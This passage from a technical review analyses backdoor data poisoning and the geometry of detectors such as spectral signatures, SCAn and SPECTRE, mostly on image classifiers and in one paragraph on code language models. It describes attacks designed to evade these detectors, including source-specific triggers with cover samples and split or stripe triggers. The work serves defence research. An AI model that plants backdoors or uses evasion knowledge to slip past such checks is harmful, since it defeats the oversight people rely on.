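The reviewers had also criticised the reliance on a single dataset, and later results were more mixed. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, reports that removing the 15% of samples with the highest spectral scores eliminated fewer than half of the poisoned samples on ImageNet and fewer than 30% on a set of German traffic signs, and that the backdoors survived retraining.

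Khaddaj and colleagues retested the method on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and measured how often the network gave triggered images their true label. For one clean-label attack, removal and retraining raised this figure from 41.9% to 85.6%, about as high as for clean images. For a dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the dataset, it rose only from 12.9% to 13.6%. That attack poisons roughly a third of the target class, so the poisoned mean is only twice as far from the class mean as the clean mean is, compared with ten times as far in the bird example. This can't fully explain the failure, because a similar attack that poisoned 1.5% of the dataset also survived, with the figure rising from 19.9% to 31.0%.

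The number of singular vectors also affects detection. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that summarise computer code, using three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. In six of the nine cases, some alternative worked better than the usual settings for such models, which use ten singular vectors. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate after retraining was 97.8% when the scores used one to three vectors and 10.8% when they used ten to fifty.

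One possible reason is that, by the covariance formula, the variance the gap adds is nearly proportional to ε when ε is small, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces it about tenfold. The trigger's direction may still be in the spectrum, but below several directions of natural variation. At 5% and 10% poison, Le and colleagues found that fewer vectors worked slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

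### Why training amplifies a trigger

Changing a single pixel barely alters an image, but in the second-to-last residual unit, where Tran and colleagues took their main measurements, the mean representation of the marked planes lies about 68 units from that of the birds. Tran and colleagues attribute this to training, because the trigger alone strongly indicates the label and a network that learns features useful for classification will therefore boost it.

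The last layer's arithmetic shows what the boost has to achieve. Suppose the patch changes a plane's representation from *h* to *h* + *c*. The network switches from "plane" to "bird" only if

$$(w_{bird} - w_{plane})\cdot c \;>\; (w_{plane} - w_{bird})\cdot h + (b_{plane} - b_{bird})$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the network classified the unmarked image as a plane. The wings, fuselage and sky contribute to this margin, and training on thousands of clean plane images increases it. The patch has to outweigh that evidence, so the layers in between must amplify a tiny difference in the input into a large one.

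A network learns the trigger quickly because it is the same in every poisoned sample. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) explains this through gradients, the corrections that each training sample makes to the network. The corrections caused by the trigger point the same way, so they add up across a batch.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured the accumulated effect directly. They put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, and grouped the networks by how many poisoned images each half included. Networks trained on more poisoned images favoured the target class more strongly on triggered images outside their training data, but their output on clean images didn't change. In another attack, with 5% of the data poisoned, the effect had already levelled off, so adding poisoned images made no difference.

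Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived exact formulas for a simple model with two classes of bell-shaped data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and flips their labels. A linear classifier can respond only to the shift in the poisoned samples' mean. Its weights tilt towards the trigger in proportion to πα, and a test input with the trigger moves a distance α in the same direction, so the total effect grows as πα².

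They then give the classifier one extra feature, which responds to the square of the input along a chosen direction. Training on clean data gives this feature no weight, while training on poisoned data gives it a weight proportional to πα². Because the feature's response to the trigger also grows as α², the trigger's effect now grows as πα⁴. To get the same effect with 100 times fewer poisoned samples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the one with the extra feature. On artificial data matched to the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST, with π at 1% and α at 1, the attack success rate was 15% without the feature and 97% with it.

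Seddik and Seddik align the feature with the trigger by hand, so part of what one would like to explain is built into the model. When they trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

Amplification also has a limit. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) analysed linear classifiers with about as many input dimensions as training samples. As the trigger in the training data gets stronger, the weight that the classifier puts on it rises to a peak and then falls. Once the poisoned samples are deep inside the target class's region, their loss is close to zero and they stop influencing the weights. In a deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the attack success rate for a test trigger of fixed strength also peaked and then declined as the training trigger got stronger.

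The poisoned training samples can stay separate from the clean ones despite this decline. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues give the weight on the trigger as a constant times α/(*B* + *C*α²). The trigger's contribution to a poisoned training sample's score is α times this weight, which levels off without falling as α grows.

Flynn and colleagues also found that triggers work best along directions in which the data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although their text states the opposite. In the formula, the required trigger strength is proportional to $1/\sqrt{v^T\Sigma^{-1}v}$, where *v* is now the trigger's direction, so it is smallest where the variance is low. This is a problem for a detector that relies on directions of high variance. However, both theories concern variance in the input, and a trained network may distribute variance differently in its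 last hidden layer.

### Estimating the trigger's shift from clean images

The amplification argument shows that a marked plane must move far enough from its unmarked original to change the label. It doesn't show that the plane ends up far from the birds. Averaged over the marked planes, the two distances are related by

$$\mu_W - \mu_D = (\mu_{plane} - \mu_{bird}) + \bar c$$

where $\mu_{plane}$ is the mean of the same planes without the patch, $\mu_{bird}$ is another name for the clean mean $\mu_D$, and $\bar c$ is the average change that the patch causes. If the patch carried planes exactly onto the birds, $\bar c$ would cancel the difference between the classes and the spectral signature would vanish.

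*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* estimates $\bar c$ without any triggered images. The defender needs the network and some clean data, in the experiments 5% of the training set. For each class *k*, the method finds the shortest vector *s* that, when added to the representation of every clean image, makes the network answer *k*:

$$\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(h_i + s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j \ne k \text{ and all } i$$

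For each competing class *j*, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so on CIFAR-10 the problem reduces to nine constraints.

In backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the vector for the target class closely resembled the change caused by the true trigger, neuron by neuron. Across six attacks, this vector was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations shorter than the average for all ten classes, while the next shortest was at most 0.6 below the average. In a clean network, the shortest was 1.5 below.

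The resemblance supports one part of the mean-shift picture, since a single vector, the same for every image, reproduces much of the trigger's effect. Guo, Tondi and Barni's test with cluster means also supported it, but their test started from a cluster of suspected samples, whereas this method uses no suspected samples.

A short $\bar c$ is compatible with the large Δ that spectral signatures rely on, because Δ is measured from the birds and $\bar c$ from the unmarked planes. If the patch moves planes only a short way across the boundary, they remain far from a typical bird. By the equation above, ‖Δ‖ is at least the distance between unmarked planes and birds minus the length of $\bar c$, so for a given pair of classes, a shorter $\bar c$ raises this minimum.

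The reconstruction cannot recover any part of the trigger's effect in directions that leave the network's output unchanged, because its solution is always a combination of the differences $w_k - w_j$. Any such part would still contribute to Δ and to the spectral signature.

To remove the backdoor, the defender continues training the network until it labels clean images correctly even with the target class's vector added. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. Training with the vectors of randomly chosen classes also reduced the attack success rate, to 4.7%, so the repair's success is weaker evidence about the trigger than the resemblance is. The random choice would have included the target's own vector about one time in ten.

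These results don't establish how close airplane images with the trigger stay to other airplane images. That requires comparing classes, which researchers did in 2019 by fitting one mixture model to all the classes.

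## 2019: how much of the original class a poisoned sample keeps

The patch could make the network label a plane "bird" in two ways. It might add something to the ordinary plane representation without removing what was there, or it might replace that representation with one that is much the same whatever picture the patch is on.

Chen and colleagues assumed the first, that the network responds to plane features and the patch together. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) likewise describes triggered inputs as having high-level features of both their true class and the trigger. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued for the second in *Demon in the Variant*. They concluded that in ordinary attacks the trigger mostly determines the representation and the rest of the image hardly matters, a condition called trigger dominance.

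The two accounts are the ends of a scale. Write *h* for the representation of an unmarked image, *m* for the average of such representations over all classes, and *t* for the average once every image carries the patch. As a rough model, the marked version of the image then has the representation

$$h' = t + \lambda\,(h - m)$$

where λ is the share of the image's own content that survives. At λ = 1, the patch moves every image by the same vector, and a marked plane stays as far from a marked truck as the unmarked pair were. At λ = 0, all marked images land on one point. Either end is compatible with the second cluster found in 2018.

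### Two hundred signs from one class

Tang and colleagues worked mainly with GTSRB, a collection of 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They pasted a small box onto 200 images from one class, gave those images the target label and trained a network. Then they added the box to images from every class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. They repeated this with more poisoned images and more source classes, averaging five runs each time.

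| Source classes | Poisoned images | Triggered images of all classes sent to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 54.6% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 83.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 95.8% |

Within the source classes, the attack success rate was at least 98.6% in every setting. Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random pictures from outside the 43 classes. The network classified at least 98.7% of these as the target class, even when its training set contained only 200 poisoned images. The team inferred that the network recognises the trigger separately from the sign and uses it as an alternative basis for assigning the target label.

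The experiment shows that the trigger's effect carries over to classes the attacker never touched, but a fixed shift with λ = 1 would produce the same pattern. Such a shift changes an image's label when it outweighs the margin by which the network preferred the true class. A small shift is enough for a random picture, which gives the network little evidence for any class, but may not be enough for a real traffic sign, which gives it a lot. In fact, 45.4% of the triggered signs were not classified as the target. If the trigger alone had determined the representation, all the triggered signs would have received the same label.

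Dominance also depends on how varied the attacker's poisoned images are. With 2,000 poisoned images, taking them from ten classes instead of one raised the rate from 67.1% to 95.8%. When every boxed image in the training data comes from one class, the data are consistent with the box working alone or only on that kind of sign, and the network seems to learn something in between. Images from ten classes have little in common except the box.

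These figures are all counts of labels, which show only which side of a boundary a representation falls on. Both teams relied on plots to examine the representations themselves. Tang and colleagues projected them onto two principal components and found that triggered images from two source classes overlapped, though not completely, and lay apart from clean images of the target class. In Chen's three-component plot of the merged digits, the poisoned samples lay near their source digits but also clustered together. That plot shows the clean fours, fives and sixes in one colour, so readers can't tell from it whether a poisoned four was closer to the fours than to the fives.

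Both plots are compatible with a λ between 0 and 1. They also leave out most of the space's dimensions. If the first component mostly shows the gap between poisoned and clean samples, only one or two components remain to show everything else, including any differences between source classes.

Chen's exclusionary reclassification test uses a newly trained network to classify the removed samples. The new network returned 90% to 98% of the removed digits to their source classes, but only 45% of the removed stop signs with yellow notes. These results show that the pictures still contain their original subject, but not that the backdoored network represents it.

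In theory, some source content can matter however strong the trigger is. In Seddik and Seddik's model without feature learning, λ = 1 by construction, because the trigger adds a displacement to the input. As the trigger gets stronger, the attack success rate levels off just below 100%, because some inputs vary so far towards their own class that the attack fails on them. The share of these inputs depends on a single number *S* and equals the probability that a normal variable is more than *S* + 1/*S* standard deviations above its mean. Since *S* + 1/*S* is at least 2, this share is at most about 2.3%.

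### Subtracting the trigger

A more direct test is to subtract the average shift, *t* − *m*, from a triggered representation, which under the model leaves *m* + λ(*h* − *m*). At λ = 0, every image would sit at the same point, and no classifier could recover the original labels. At λ = 1, the subtraction would restore each image's original representation, *h*, exactly.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ran a version of this test. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each. An extra summary token collects information from the others, and the network classifies the image from that token's final value. For each layer, the team averaged the difference in activations between paired images with and without the trigger. They then subtracted this average from the activations of triggered images,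 at the layer where the subtraction began to have the most effect.

They also tried a more drastic intervention. For a unit vector $\hat r$ along the average difference, they replaced each weight matrix *W* that writes to the tokens with

$$W_{new} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^T W$$

so that no layer could write anything along that direction. The table gives averages over 33 backdoored networks with attack success rates of at least 90%.

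| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images given their original label | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| After subtraction from the summary token | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% |
| After subtraction from all tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% |
| After removing the direction from the weights | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Clean accuracy after that removal | 93.9% | 78.0% | 70.4% |

Editing the weights recovered the most labels, but it is the least informative about λ. The edit prevents the trigger signal from forming, so the result doesn't show whether the images' content survives alongside that signal. Subtracting from all tokens has a similar weakness, because for fixed patches it works best in the earliest layers, where the network has barely begun to process the trigger.

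The summary token is the closest counterpart to the last hidden layer. Subtraction there recovered only about a fifth of the labels, but guessing on CIFAR-100 would recover about one in a hundred, so a good deal of information about the original class must survive in at least some of these networks. The figures may understate how much survives, because the other tokens still carry the trigger and can pass it on, and because Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the subtraction. They also warn that subtracting in late layers may simply stop the network from predicting the target class.

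So Chen's account and Tang's can both be partly right. The trigger is strong enough to decide the label, and it pulls images from different classes together, but it doesn't erase the features of their original classes. Some defences can work only if those features remain. *Neural Polarizer* (2023) and its successor *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) insert one linear layer into a backdoored network to filter out the trigger's features and keep the rest, so that a triggered image gets its true label.

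### A trigger that works on one class

Tang and colleagues then designed the targeted contamination attack (TaCT) to break trigger dominance by creating a source-specific backdoor. In the running example, the attacker still labels marked planes "bird", but also adds cover samples, which are marked trucks and ships with their correct labels. To fit these samples, the network has to learn that the patch means "bird" only on a plane.

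This would be impossible under full dominance, because marked planes and marked trucks would share a representation and the last layer would have to give them the same label. The representation of a marked image must therefore contain enough information about its source class for the last layer, acting as a linear probe, to tell planes from the rest.

Cover samples also limit how hard the trigger can push. Suppose the patch shifts every representation by *c*, and let $m_{plane}$ and $m_{truck}$ be the margins by which the network prefers "plane" and "truck" to "bird" when there is no patch. The attack needs

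$$(w_{bird} - w_{plane})\cdot c > m_{plane} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (w_{bird} - w_{truck})\cdot c < m_{truck}$$

An ordinary attack imposes only the first condition, and training can keep lowering the loss by making the shift larger. With cover samples, too large a shift towards "bird" would cause the trucks to be classified as birds too. This may be why the poisoned samples end up closer to the clean ones.

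The network could still satisfy both conditions without blending the marked planes in with the birds, by moving them just across the boundary and leaving them roughly where they were. The limit also applies only to directions that affect the output, and a network that responds to the patch only after recognising a plane could avoid it. The rule forces the representation to contain both trigger and source content, but only experiments can show whether the poisoned samples become hard to find.

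The attack needed few cover samples. On GTSRB, with poisoned samples making up 2% of the training data, the trigger would have sent roughly 60% of all images to the target class without cover samples. Adding 0.1% cover samples, about 40 images, cut the rate for images outside the source class to 12.1%, while 97.0% of triggered images from the source class still went to the target. With 1% cover samples, the rates were 4.7% for images outside the source class and 98.0% for images from it. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 96%.

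In a plot of two principal components, the poisoned samples now overlapped with the clean members of the target class, so 2-means separated them less well. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks on GTSRB with each kind of backdoor and set the silhouette threshold so that activation clustering would catch 95% of the poisoned classes. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged none of the clean classes with ordinary backdoors and 77.5% with source-specific ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 0% and 21.1%.

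They didn't report a test of spectral signatures, which they dismissed as a special version of activation clustering. That description is inaccurate because Tran's method ranks samples along the top singular vector and doesn't have to recover two clusters.

The detector STRIP gives a cleaner test of dominance because it doesn't use representations. It blends a suspect image with random clean ones and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. A dominant trigger should determine the label in nearly every blend. At a 95% detection rate on GTSRB, STRIP wrongly flagged 1.8% of clean images under ordinary attacks and 75.4% under the source-specific attack. Blending only with images of the source class should have made the trigger more effective, but the false-alarm rate was still 54.2%, perhaps because overlaying two signs spoils the features of both. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of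 Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) still describes most defences as ineffective against source-specific backdoors.

Evidence from the weights also suggests that the backdoor is a separate shortcut. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the backdoor task and those of the clean task. For a simple patch on CIFAR-10, the angle was 79 degrees by the end of training, close to a right angle, so learning one task barely disturbed the other. The gradients were less perpendicular when the patch attacks were label-specific. However, the angle measures how the tasks share weights, not where the poisoned samples lie.

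### One group or two

Tang and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, or SCAn. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look at one class at a time. SCAn uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It borrows a model from face recognition, in which every representation *r* in class *t* is a sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

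The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for the whole class. The variation ε covers differences such as lighting, angle or facial expression, and is assumed to follow the same distribution in every class. Both are normally distributed, with covariance matrices $S_\mu$ between classes and $S_\varepsilon$ within them.

SCAn estimates the two matrices from a small set of clean images. It alternates between splitting each representation into identity and variation, given the current matrices, and recomputing the matrices from the split. It then takes each class of the suspect training set and fits two groups with separate means, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the same covariance $S_\varepsilon$. The fit starts from a random division, calculates the means, projects every sample onto

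$$v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

divides the samples again at the midpoint between the projected means, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

The last step is a likelihood-ratio test, which asks how much better two groups explain the class than one does:

$$J = \sum_{r}\big[d^2(r,\mu_t) - d^2(r,\mu_j)\big], \qquad d^2(r,\mu) = (r-\mu)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

Here *j* is the group to which SCAn assigned the sample. If $\mu_t$ is simply the mean of all *n* samples and a share ε′ of them belongs to the second group, the sum reduces to

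$$J = n\,\varepsilon'(1-\varepsilon')\,\Delta^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mu_1-\mu_2$$

This is almost the quantity that 2-means maximises. The difference is the matrix in the middle, which measures the gap in units of ordinary variation and not in raw distance. (The resulting measure is called the Mahalanobis distance.)

Suppose, for example, that the marked planes make up one eleventh of the class and lie 2 units from the birds, in a direction where birds have a standard deviation of 0.5. In some unrelated direction, birds have a standard deviation of 3. By the earlier rough calculation, the true split has a value of 0.083 × 2², or 0.33, and an even cut through the birds has a value of 0.64 × 3², or 5.8, so 2-means will cut the birds in half. After rescaling, the gap is 4 standard deviations wide. The true split now has a value of 1.3 and the even cut 0.64, so 2-means will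 separate the planes from the birds.

Even a clean class fits two groups a little better than one. SCAn therefore compares each class's *J* with the median over all classes and flags the class if the difference exceeds about 7.4 times the typical deviation. This requires most classes to be clean. When Tang and colleagues planted several triggers with different targets, SCAn began to miss some poisoned classes at eight triggers, though more clean data helped.

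Against the source-specific attack, the method wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10 at a 95% detection rate. It could estimate the covariances from a set of supposedly clean images 0.3% the size of the dataset, and it still worked when up to 17% of those images were poisoned.

SCAn separates poisoned samples from clean ones with a flat boundary in the same representation space, which undercuts Tang's description of them as almost indistinguishable. The attack had removed the separation along the directions of greatest variance, which are the ones a principal-component plot displays.

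### Do all classes vary alike?

Gao and colleagues doubted that, in general, all classes share one kind of variation. The assumption is plausible for faces, since anyone can smile or turn away from the light, but a class of "warning signs" that mixes road dips with pedestrian crossings varies in ways that a class of stop signs doesn't. Tang and colleagues saw a mild case of this problem in a large collection of faces. Classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person scored higher than other clean classes because they also contained a mixture of two groups, though they still scored well below the poisoned classes.

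The fit also assumes that poisoned samples vary in the same way as clean ones. Whether they do depends partly on λ. If the trigger dominates, the poisoned samples should vary less than clean ones. If source content survives and the poisoned samples come from many classes, they should vary more, because differences between those classes add to the ordinary variation. The assumption fits best when source content survives and all the poisoned samples come from one class, as in Tang's attack.

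Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, found that about 60% of the features in the representations did not have a bell-shaped distribution. This alone did little harm to detection, since SCAn still had an F1 score of 96.2% on GTSRB when the trigger looked the same in every image. But when the trigger differed from image to image, SCAn's score fell to 36.9%, and activation clustering's fell from 92.5% to 11.1%.

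Ma and colleagues' explanation is that such triggers leave little difference between the two means. Their own detector, Beatrix, compares products of activations as well. For a group with mean μ and covariance *S*, the average of $rr^T$ is

$$E[rr^T] = \mu\mu^T + S$$

so two groups with the same mean still differ if their activations vary together in different ways. Beatrix also uses higher powers of the activations. It scored 91.1% on the same attack, which means that the poisoned representations were still distinctive, only not in their average position.

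The attacker in that experiment had more power than Tang's, because they trained the trigger generator together with the network. When Qi and colleagues used the same kind of trigger to poison CIFAR-10 without changing the training process, the silhouette score was 0.44, almost as high as for a fixed patch. Variable triggers alone don't seem to remove the separation.

### The attack retested

Qi and colleagues also re-examined the source-specific attack, with 150 poisoned samples and 150 cover samples on CIFAR-10. They trained with ordinary data augmentation (random flips and crops) and plotted the target class with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together. The poisoned samples were still visibly separate. Their silhouette score was 0.29, between the scores for the patch trigger (0.47) and the blended trigger (0.26).

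On the same samples, activation clustering removed 33.1% of the poison, spectral signatures removed 62.9%, and SCAn and SPECTRE both removed all of it. SPECTRE, a 2021 detector, uses robust whitening to rescale the data before looking for outliers. Cleaning the data with SPECTRE and retraining the network reduced the attack success rate from 96.5% to 1.7%.

SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample even when there were only 100 or 50. Qi and colleagues then replaced the single trigger with four, choosing one at random for each poisoned sample, and SPECTRE removed between 90% and 99.3% of them.

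Augmentation can change a detector's performance considerably, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the defence. These results therefore don't isolate the effect of augmentation. The plot shows that poisoned and clean samples still separate when the network is trained with augmentation, but the perfect removal rates could come from either kind of training.

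When 0.3% of the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset was poisoned and another 0.3% was used as cover, the attack succeeded every time, and SCAn, SPECTRE and activation clustering removed none of the poison. Spectral signatures removed 97.5% of it but also discarded 17.8% of the clean images. SCAn had worked against the same attack on the same dataset in Tang's experiments, where 2% of the data was poisoned. By the formula for *J*, SCAn's evidence weakens as the number of poisoned samples falls, even if the gap stays the same.

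A score of zero can also come from the decision rule, so the zeros for SCAn and SPECTRE don't show that the poisoned and clean samples had merged. In this test SCAn discarded no clean images either, so it had flagged no class. SPECTRE removes samples only from the class it scores as most suspicious, and if it picks the wrong class it removes no poison, however well separated the poisoned samples are.

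## 2021: finding separation in directions of low variance

SCAn measures a gap relative to how much clean samples vary in the same direction, but the defender needs some clean images to estimate that variation. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by estimating the clean variation from the suspect class itself, including any poisoned samples. It finds poisoned samples that both 2-means and the top singular vector miss.

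### A wide gap along a narrow axis

Suppose that representations have only two coordinates, and that clean members of a class have variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Poisoned samples make up 5% of the class. They vary as the clean ones do, but their mean is shifted by 5 along the second axis. By the covariance formula, the shift adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 25 \approx 1.2$$

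to the variance along that axis. The class as a whole then has variance 100 along the first axis and about 2.2 along the second, so the top singular vector is the first axis, where the two groups have the same mean. A defender who removes the 7.5% of samples with the highest scores will catch about 7.5% of the poison, the same as by picking at random. For the second axis to overtake the first, the shift would have to be about 46.

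Yet the groups barely overlap. They are five standard deviations apart on the second axis, and a threshold halfway between them would misplace fewer than 1% of each.

Whitening makes this gap easy to find. Divide each coordinate by the standard deviation of the clean samples, 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Clean samples now have variance 1 in both directions and the shift is still 5, so the class has variance 1 along the first axis and 2.2 along the second. The top direction is now the second axis, and removing the same 7.5% of samples catches more than 99% of the poison. With more coordinates, the same step is

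$$\tilde h = \Sigma_D^{-1/2}(h - \mu_D)$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\Sigma_D$ are again the mean and covariance of the clean samples.

Real networks show the same geometry. Hayase and colleagues plotted the representations of a class containing 250 poisoned samples along their top two directions of variance, and the poisoned samples were indistinguishable from the clean ones. The two groups separated in a different plane, chosen using the true labels, where the representations varied less.

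The defender has to whiten with the covariance of the clean samples alone. If the example is whitened with the covariance of the whole class, where the variances are 100 and 2.2, both axes end up with variance exactly 1 and neither stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) uses a similar construction to show that the top direction after ordinary whitening is effectively random. It also shows that filtering along a wrong direction can increase the share of poisoned samples, because the filter removes only clean samples if all the poison lies near the centre of that direction.

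### Estimating clean variation from poisoned data

SPECTRE takes its estimator from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017). If data follow a normal distribution, their covariance determines how much any quadratic function of the coordinates should vary. A group of outliers makes at least one of these functions vary more than expected. The algorithm finds the function with the greatest excess variation, discards the samples that give it the most extreme values, estimates the covariance again, and repeats until no large excess remains.

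This procedure assumes a mean of zero, so the algorithm first pairs samples and uses their differences. Once it has the covariance, it whitens the original samples and runs a similar filter to find their mean.

Accuracy is guaranteed only with roughly *d*²/ε² samples in *d* dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 clean images per class and representations of 4,096 numbers, for which *d*² alone is about 17 million. SPECTRE therefore first projects the class onto its top *k* singular vectors, with *k* at most about 100. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance in that smaller space, whitens every sample and scores the results. As with spectral signatures, the defender removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples and retrains.

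The projection partly works against the method's purpose, because it discards the lowest-variance directions before whitening can amplify anything in them. SPECTRE can recover a gap along the direction with the fiftieth-highest variance, but not along the one with the two-thousandth.

### The quantum-entropy score

Whitening leaves the choice of how to score a sample. The squared length of $\tilde h$ counts every direction equally, while the squared projection onto the top direction counts only one. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, had proposed a score between these two for data with several kinds of outlier, and found that it worked especially well when the ordinary points varied about equally in all directions. SPECTRE uses a variant:

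$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^T Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is its largest variance in any direction. Clean data alone would give variance 1 everywhere, so $\tilde\Sigma - I$ measures the excess. The exponential turns the excess in each direction into a weight. With α = 4, the value in all the experiments, the top direction counts about 55 times as much as a direction with no excess, and a direction with half the top excess counts about 7 times as much. (The name comes from quantum physics, whose formula for entropy Dong and colleagues use to spread the weight over many directions.)

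At α = 0 the score is the squared length divided by *k*, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues found attacks that defeat each extreme. The table gives the number of poisoned samples left after removal.

| Poisoned samples | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one trigger | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
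| 250, split between two triggers | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 62, split among three triggers | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Length separates triggered inputs from clean ones poorly when the signal is confined to one direction, because the other directions add noise. In 50 whitened dimensions, the squared length of a clean sample averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A shift of 5 in one direction raises that average by 25, or 2.5 standard deviations, while the same shift measured along that direction is 5 standard deviations.

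In the attack with 500 samples and one trigger, the top direction didn't separate the groups well because the poisoned samples varied widely among themselves in many directions. The covariance formula includes this variation as the term $\varepsilon\Sigma_W$, which can turn the top direction away from the line joining the means. In this attack, the two were 35.7 degrees apart.

### Choosing *k* and the target class

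No fixed number of dimensions *k* worked for every attack. With 31 poisoned samples split between two triggers, SPECTRE needed at least 85 dimensions to include the direction that separated poisoned samples from clean ones. With 500 correctly labelled poisoned samples, *k* could be no higher than 55, because clean samples had too many extreme values in the lower-variance directions, which distorted the covariance estimate.

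A defender can't see how much poison each *k* removes, so SPECTRE chooses *k* using a score the defender can compute. For each *k*, it removes the most suspicious samples, computes the covariance of the rest, whitens the whole class with that covariance, and takes the average quantum-entropy score. If the removed samples were poisoned, they should now stand out and raise the average, so SPECTRE keeps the *k* with the highest average. Across the attacks, this method removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, compared with 76.5% on average and none in the worst case for a fixed *k* of 20.

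SPECTRE applies the same measure to every class and treats the class with the highest value as the target. This picked the right class in every experiment where the attack success rate was above 33%. But the rule has no threshold, so it would also select a target class in a clean dataset.

### Split triggers, stripes and real deer

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with pictures of trucks labelled "deer". In the split attacks, Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned samples into two or three groups and gave each group a different coloured pixel. At test time they added all the pixels at once. If each pixel shifts the representation in its own direction, using three groups cuts the variance added along each direction to about a third. The periodic attacks instead added faint stripes across the whole picture.

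The table gives attack success rates before any defence and after removal and retraining. Hayase and colleagues gave the 2-means defence an unusual advantage by specifying which of its two clusters held more poison.

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | No defence | Spectral signatures | 2-means | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
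| Two pixels, split | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Two sets of stripes, split | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |

Each attack success rate comes from a single training run, and the runs vary. With 125 one-pixel poisoned samples, spectral signatures removed none of them, yet the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after retraining. The number of poisoned samples removed is a steadier measure. With 250 poisoned samples, spectral signatures removed 103 and SPECTRE removed 249.

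In 2018, stronger backdoors were easier to detect, but the stripes don't fully fit that pattern. The network had learned the trigger almost perfectly, yet the top singular vector exposed only 19 of 500 poisoned samples. SPECTRE removed 493. So the well-learned trigger did separate poisoned samples from clean ones, but not in the direction where the class varied most.

In the split attacks, samples carrying different pixels formed distinct clusters after whitening, so the network had not mapped them all to one "backdoor" location. The effects of the pixels also seem to accumulate. In the three-way attack with 500 samples, the attack success rate was 74.2% with one pixel at test time and 99.0% with all three.

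In the correctly labelled attacks, the poisoned samples were pictures of real deer. The attacker put a small patch in every corner and made the deer hard to recognise, either with small adversarial changes or by blending them with other images through a generative network, so the network under attack came to rely on the patch. In every one of these attacks that succeeded more than 10% of the time, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned samples. The separation therefore doesn't depend on leftover features of trucks or planes, although the adversarial changes may have contributed by pushing the deer towards other classes.

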